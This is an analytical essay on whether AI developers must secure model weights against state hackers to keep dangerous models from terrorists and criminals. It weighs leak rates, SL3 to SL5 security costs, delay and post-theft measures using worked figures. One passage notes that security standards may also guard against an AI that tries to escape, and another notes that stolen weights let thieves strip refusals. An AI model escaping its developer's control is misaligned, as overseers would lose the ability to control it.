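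A correct forecast about one model can tell us little about the next. In May 2022, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether OPT-175B, a large model that Meta was sharing with selected researchers, would leak or be hacked before 2023. The 57 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and it didn't leak. LLaMA leaked about two months after the deadline. Meta had shared it in much the same way, but many more people wanted it. Similarly, a state that has kept an older stolen model secret might fail to protect one that criminals have heard about.

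### From possession to harm

All these figures cover only possession, not the harm that might follow. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat. A group with the weights can remove the model's refusals, so the main remaining limits are the model's abilities and the group's own. If one recipient in twenty caused a catastrophe that it couldn't have managed with a free model, the 7% in the worked example would become about 0.3%. One in twenty may be far too high for biological weapons, because few groups have the staff and laboratories, but most hacking gangs would probably use the model in some way.

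The formula also leaves out the number of recipients. It counts a private sale to one gang and a file posted on a public forum as the same event, although the second could reach every capable group in the world. Suppose a direct thief keeps the model to itself, while half of all leaks from states end in publication and reach ten capable groups, and the other half reach one. A leak from a state would then reach 5.5 groups on average. Even before the developer improved its security, the model would reach an expected 0.26 groups through states and 0.20 through direct theft. But a criminal gang that stole the weights might also publish or resell them, and direct theft would then be the larger problem again until the developer improved its security.

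## Does preventing terrorist and criminal misuse require security against states?

Suppose a developer has made it very unlikely that a gang or a disgruntled employee could steal its weights, and cares only about keeping them from terrorists and criminals. Protection against intelligence services is worth paying for only to the extent that states would otherwise steal the model and let it reach such groups while access to it still mattered. In the worked example, the chance of this happening was about 5% per model. The inputs are so uncertain that the same reasoning could justify spending billions or almost nothing.

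### The case for yes

A rule meant to keep a model from small groups should be judged by whether small groups get the model, regardless of who stole it first. If states can get past SL3 and sometimes lose the models they steal, a developer can meet SL3 and still fail to keep its model from small groups.

The risks of terrorist misuse and state theft also tend to grow together. A model that could help a small group make a new pathogen is probably also very good at research, software and espionage, so it is the kind of model foreign governments most want to steal.

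Another argument for stronger security is that weaker attackers may become more capable, whatever states do with their copies. RAND based its levels on what each kind of attacker could do in 2024, and warned that this might change substantially. Sella Nevo, the lead author of that work, expects AI to make poorly resourced attackers more dangerous (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). Banerjee considers whether AI could help much weaker groups steal from the leading developers, though he thinks it very unlikely. It looks slightly more likely since three researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026. If gangs acquire the abilities that intelligence services had in 2024, a developer will need something like SL4 just to keep gangs out.

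Few authors make the argument about onward transfer explicitly. *AI Security Priorities* comes closest, pointing out that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones, possibly without any of the precautions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how developers can reach SL5, and says that theft would significantly increase the risk of dangerous AI spreading to more actors. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), who used to work on security at Anthropic, gives catastrophic misuse as one reason to want SL5. But he seems to worry mainly about the thief, because he thinks anyone willing to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it. None of these works estimates how often a state would lose its copy.

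Most calls for state-proof security have other motives:

- The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, wants to preserve America's lead over China. It worries that China could use stolen models in its armed forces and distil them into cheap competitors.
- IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is about the theft of intellectual property and about sabotage.
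- The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading AI companies, mainly has in mind a company about to automate its own AI research (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*).
- *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, treats theft by a state as a very large risk in itself.

However excellent these reasons may be, they don't support the claim that stopping terrorists requires stopping states, because they would be just as good if every state that stole a model guarded its copy perfectly. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, also lists the dangers from terrorists and states separately. One entry covers a terrorist who gets an unguarded model and makes a bioweapon, and others cover states that steal a model and misuse it themselves.

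A developer's reason for securing its models also affects what it has to build. The Task Force bases its rules for buildings on the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues say the choice of which rules apply depends on whether the developer is worried only about theft of the weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research ideas and an AI that tries to escape. A developer concerned only with terrorists and criminals could probably leave out some of the protections.

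### *Superintelligence Strategy* and the case for no

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case against requiring security against states. It warns that the spread of "capable AI hackers and virologists" would make catastrophes easier to cause. But it proposes securing weights against terrorists and insiders with ideological motives, and calls security against a superpower implausible.

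*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a commentary that summarises the paper's main arguments, describes state-proof security as "a remarkably daunting task" and arguably much less crucial than security against non-state actors and insiders, which it puts at "SL3 or SL4". Even that level may be higher than the leading companies have now.

The argument rests partly on feasibility. If no affordable defence can keep out a superpower determined to steal the weights, trying to build one takes money away from stopping insiders and gangs, which a company can do. The argument also compares theft with publication. Hendrycks and colleagues think the public release of weights may be by far the greater threat, because it gives everyone the model at once. A government that worries about terrorists but lets companies publish equally dangerous models would gain very little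 by making one company secure against states.

They also think that rival states have a common interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. If terrorists got hold of a stolen model that could help make such weapons, the state that stole it would be in danger too, so that state has reason to guard it.

As part of their strategy, they expect states to deter each other from racing to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. That requires some knowledge of what rivals are building, which perfect security could limit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also lists as an open question whether tight security could be harmful because other countries would see less of a country's AI work. But a government can learn roughly what a rival is doing without copying its weights, so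 this doesn't seem a good reason to leave the weights easy to steal.

The position depends on the containment assumption in its step from theft to terrorism. A common interest in stopping terrorists makes a state less willing to give away or publish a dangerous model, but it doesn't make the state's contractors honest or its servers secure. The NSA didn't want North Korea or criminals to have EternalBlue, but both got it after it leaked.

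The common interest is also much stronger for some models than for others. China, Russia and the United States would all suffer in a pandemic, and all three have fought jihadist groups. Ransomware is different, because Russia has protected gangs that mostly extort money from people elsewhere. Even where the superpowers share an interest, a smaller state that steals a model or buys a copy may not share it.

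Publishing a model is certain to make it available to criminals, while theft by a state only might, so the comparison with publication is valid to that extent. But it offers little reassurance to a developer that has already decided a model is too dangerous to publish, because a leak from the state that stole it could make the same file public.

### What would SL4 and SL5 cost?

Even SL4 would change how a company works. RAND's list includes banning personal devices near the machines that hold the weights, vetting investors, and putting leak prevention before other goals. The security team would also have the authority to refuse compromises that other managers wanted. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these that slow people down. Some insisted that the weights can't be safe unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

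The most detailed plan for SL5 is the Task Force's draft standard of March 2026. The network used to develop and run the model would have no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay in isolated enclaves within that network. Each enclave would be confined to a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Anything too large for that limit would have to be moved on an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, as companies increasingly want to do.

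The company couldn't simply buy the right equipment either. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protections. Commercial chipmakers also don't design their chips to resist physical attacks, and persuading them to change their designs takes years.

Staffing may be even harder. Under the draft, anyone who enters the most sensitive areas without an escort needs the highest of five levels of vetting, and two people must be present. The drafters aren't sure that private vetting can be good enough without the government's help. In *Security*, a talk given the year before, Thiergart (2025) explained why the government's usual methods don't suit the companies. Many of their key engineers aren't American citizens, official clearances take too long, and dividing staff into sealed compartments would reduce productivity too much. He also said that few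 top engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

Published cost estimates are rough. Ladish guessed about a third of a company's total budget, but stressed that he had no well-calibrated figure. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities, owned by the government and run with industry, would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for security, but not absurd compared with the hundreds of billions a year that, according to IAPS, American companies were planning to invest, mostly in AI data centres. Including the protections from the start is much cheaper than adding them to finished buildings.

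The time required is a little clearer. In 2024 RAND said SL5 was not possible, and Ladish took its work to suggest that getting there would take up to five years of research. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Nevo also recommends building this option without necessarily using it, so that it doesn't slow anyone down until a model is dangerous enough to need it.

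RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models and says companies could build them today with proven technology. The buildings would have limited connections and fixed software, and few people would be allowed inside. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They might also suit models too dangerous to release, though they wouldn't suit a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Models too dangerous to release are the most likely to be far more capable than anything criminals can download.

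### Is it worth merely delaying a state?

Even if SL5 is years away, a developer might be able to protect a model from a state for six months. Whether that helps depends on how long the model stays dangerous.

If a hacking model will be ahead of free models for a year, and a state that steals it immediately has a 10% yearly rate of losing its copy, the chance of a leak within that year is 9.5%. Delaying the theft by six months leaves only six months for a leak to matter, which cuts the chance by about half, to 4.9%. For a model whose knowledge of pathogens will stay ahead for five years, the same delay cuts the chance only from 39% to 36%. Delay is therefore more useful against hacking than against the more frightening danger of pathogens.

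Partial measures also reduce the number of thieves. Ladish thinks SL4 could keep out weaker states and stronger ones that have higher priorities. That could matter more if weaker states are also worse at guarding secrets. Suppose five states would steal a model protected only at SL3. Two are very capable and each have a 5% chance of leaking it in a year, while the other three each have a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 50%. If SL4 stops the weaker three, that chance falls to under 10%, although the two most dangerous thieves still have the model.

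Those leak rates are invented, and the losses at the NSA and the CIA show that even capable agencies can fail to keep their secrets. A state that steals a model despite SL4 might also give a copy to a state that SL4 kept out. Even so, SL4 is more useful to a developer worried about misuse than to one worried about China's progress in AI, who gains little from stopping every state but China.

Thiergart argues that even incomplete work towards SL5 would make attacks much more expensive. Ladish explains why this could deter a state that can break into almost anything. Each use of a zero-day risks revealing it, and a replacement can cost millions, so a state with many targets may choose an easier one. A government that makes AI its top priority presumably won't be deterred, and a leading developer has to expect such an attacker.

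### Measures after a theft

A government that can't prevent a theft may still be able to reduce the harm from it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn–Lugar programme as a precedent for helping a rival guard something dangerous. It began in 1991, when the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons. The United States paid for better locks, fences and record-keeping at former Soviet sites, deactivated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads, and helped find civilian work for scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills. The programme therefore dealt with leaks and insiders, which remain a risk even when states share an interest in stopping terrorists.

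A stolen model would be a harder case. The state that stole it would have to admit the theft before accepting help, and the victim would seem to be rewarding the theft. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare it with the records, but they can't prove that a government has no other copy of a file. The programme also depended on Russia being short of money and fairly friendly. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and later ended most of the remaining cooperation.

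Rival governments might do better to agree on how to store any dangerous model, including their own. Each could then guard a stolen copy to the same standard without admitting that it had one. The agreement would be difficult to verify, but a state might keep to it out of self-interest. It couldn't bring back a copy that had already become public. At most, both governments could order hosting companies to take the file down, which would hinder few people other than casual users.

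Hendrycks and colleagues would instead target the recipients, by controlling AI chips so that dangerous groups can't get them. This could seriously hinder a group trying to train its own frontier model, but it is much less effective against one that only wants to run a stolen model, because smugglers can hide a few servers far more easily than a data centre. Customer checks by companies that rent out chips would probably catch more people than export controls. After a model is published, these checks could still limit attacks that need hundreds of copies running at once, but they couldn't stop someone from asking one copy about virology.

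A warning is valuable mainly before the model spreads. If a developer learns that a state has its weights, it can tell software makers which flaws the model is good at finding, and warn companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully. It can also close the way in before its next model is ready. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better sharing of threats and incidents second among all the measures they considered for AI security, behind only a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. (Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, though sharing incidents isn't an obvious source of business for it.)

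At present the warning might not arrive. IAPS reports that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. Most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents. If the concern is misuse by non-state actors, the fact that the hacker was acting alone should have been a reason to report the breach. Telling the public carries a risk, though, since a gang that didn't know a stolen copy existed might look for a seller. A confidential report to the government and the affected defenders avoids most of that risk.

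Defences against the attacks themselves are the only measures that remain as effective after a model becomes public. Once a software flaw is fixed, no attacker can exploit it, and a vaccine works the same way whether terrorists used a stolen model, a free one or a skilled microbiologist. These defences also help if no model is ever stolen. But they can come too slowly, because, as Nevo points out, defenders often need tests, approvals and coordination before they can use a new tool, while attackers can use it immediately. A developer can't build a disease-monitoring system by itself, but it can give defenders early access to its model, which is a real advantage against hacking.

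### A test for developers and regulators

Putting these arguments together, state-level protection is justified on misuse grounds alone when the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Could a small group use the model to cause a disaster that it couldn't cause with the best free model, and that defenders couldn't quickly learn to prevent?
2. Will the model stay ahead of free ones long enough for a state to steal it and then lose it? A gap of a year or more is a reasonable threshold, because leaks at plausible rates rarely happen within weeks.
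3. Could a state that might lose the copy, sell it or give it away get past the present defences? If the likely thieves are middling states, SL4 may be enough. If they are the most capable ones, only something close to SL5 will do.
4. Would the protection close off most of the ways to get such a model? Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 5% chance of losing its model to a non-state group through a state. The total risk is about 14%. If one company removes its share completely, 10% remains.

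The last question is mostly for regulators. A company that adopted SL5 alone would pay the full cost but reduce the danger by less than a third, and its competitors would move ahead. Nevo gives similar reasons for expecting the market to provide too little security. A rule for all three companies would avoid this problem, but it couldn't bind developers abroad, and multipliercg notes that most publicly known frontier Chinese models are open-weight anyway.

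*Public Safety*, published by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists two main ways widely available weights could endanger the public. They could help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they could automate the search for software flaws that attackers can exploit. Applying the test to one capability of each kind gives different results.

The biological example is a model that can help a well-funded group create a new pathogen as harmful as COVID-19, three years before free models can. The other is a model that can break into company networks by itself, six months before free models can. Both examples assume that better security cuts the chance of a state stealing the model from 50% to 10%, that the stolen copy leaks from the state at a rate of 10% a year, and that a leak reaches ten capable groups.

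| | New pathogen | Automated break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance that a state steals the model | 40 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
| Chance that a stolen copy gets out in time | 26% | 4.9% |
| Chance that the ten groups cause the harm | 2% | 100% |
| Size of the harm | $30 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected harm avoided | $62 billion | $0.2 billion |

The harm from the pathogen is $10 trillion in lost output plus 20 million deaths, valued at $1 million each. For hacking, each gang does an extra $1 billion of damage, for a total about as bad as NotPetya.

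On these figures, it would be worth spending tens of billions of dollars on security to prevent the pathogen, but less than $1 billion to protect the hacking model. But the 2% assumes that each group has a 1 in 500 chance of making and using such a weapon, which is the top of Anthropic's range. At 1 in 10,000 the benefit is about $3 billion, and at 1 in 200,000, the bottom of the range, it is about $160 million. The decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows well. A regulator could reasonably require developers to publish and explain their own estimates. It should also allow for pathogens much worse than COVID-19, which would raise all three benefit figures.

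For the biological model, the developer may have a cheaper option than putting the whole company behind SL5 defences. It could remove dangerous biological knowledge from the model it sells and keep a separate model for vetted scientists in an isolated building of the kind RAND proposes. A few hundred researchers can put up with fixed software and slow connections. This works only if the public model really lacks the knowledge, which has seldom been true so far.

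The hacking model fails the test mainly because its advantage would be short-lived. A leak would have to cause about $500 billion of damage to justify spending $10 billion on the model's security. A model that could shut down electricity grids could conceivably cause that much, and an unreleased model might be well over six months ahead. But SL3, some of the cheaper SL4 measures (such as a limit on outgoing data) and a head start for defenders look like better value for an ordinary improvement in hacking.

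If a model can help with both biological attacks and hacking, its developer has to give it the protection that the biological risk requires, even if the hacking risk alone would justify less.
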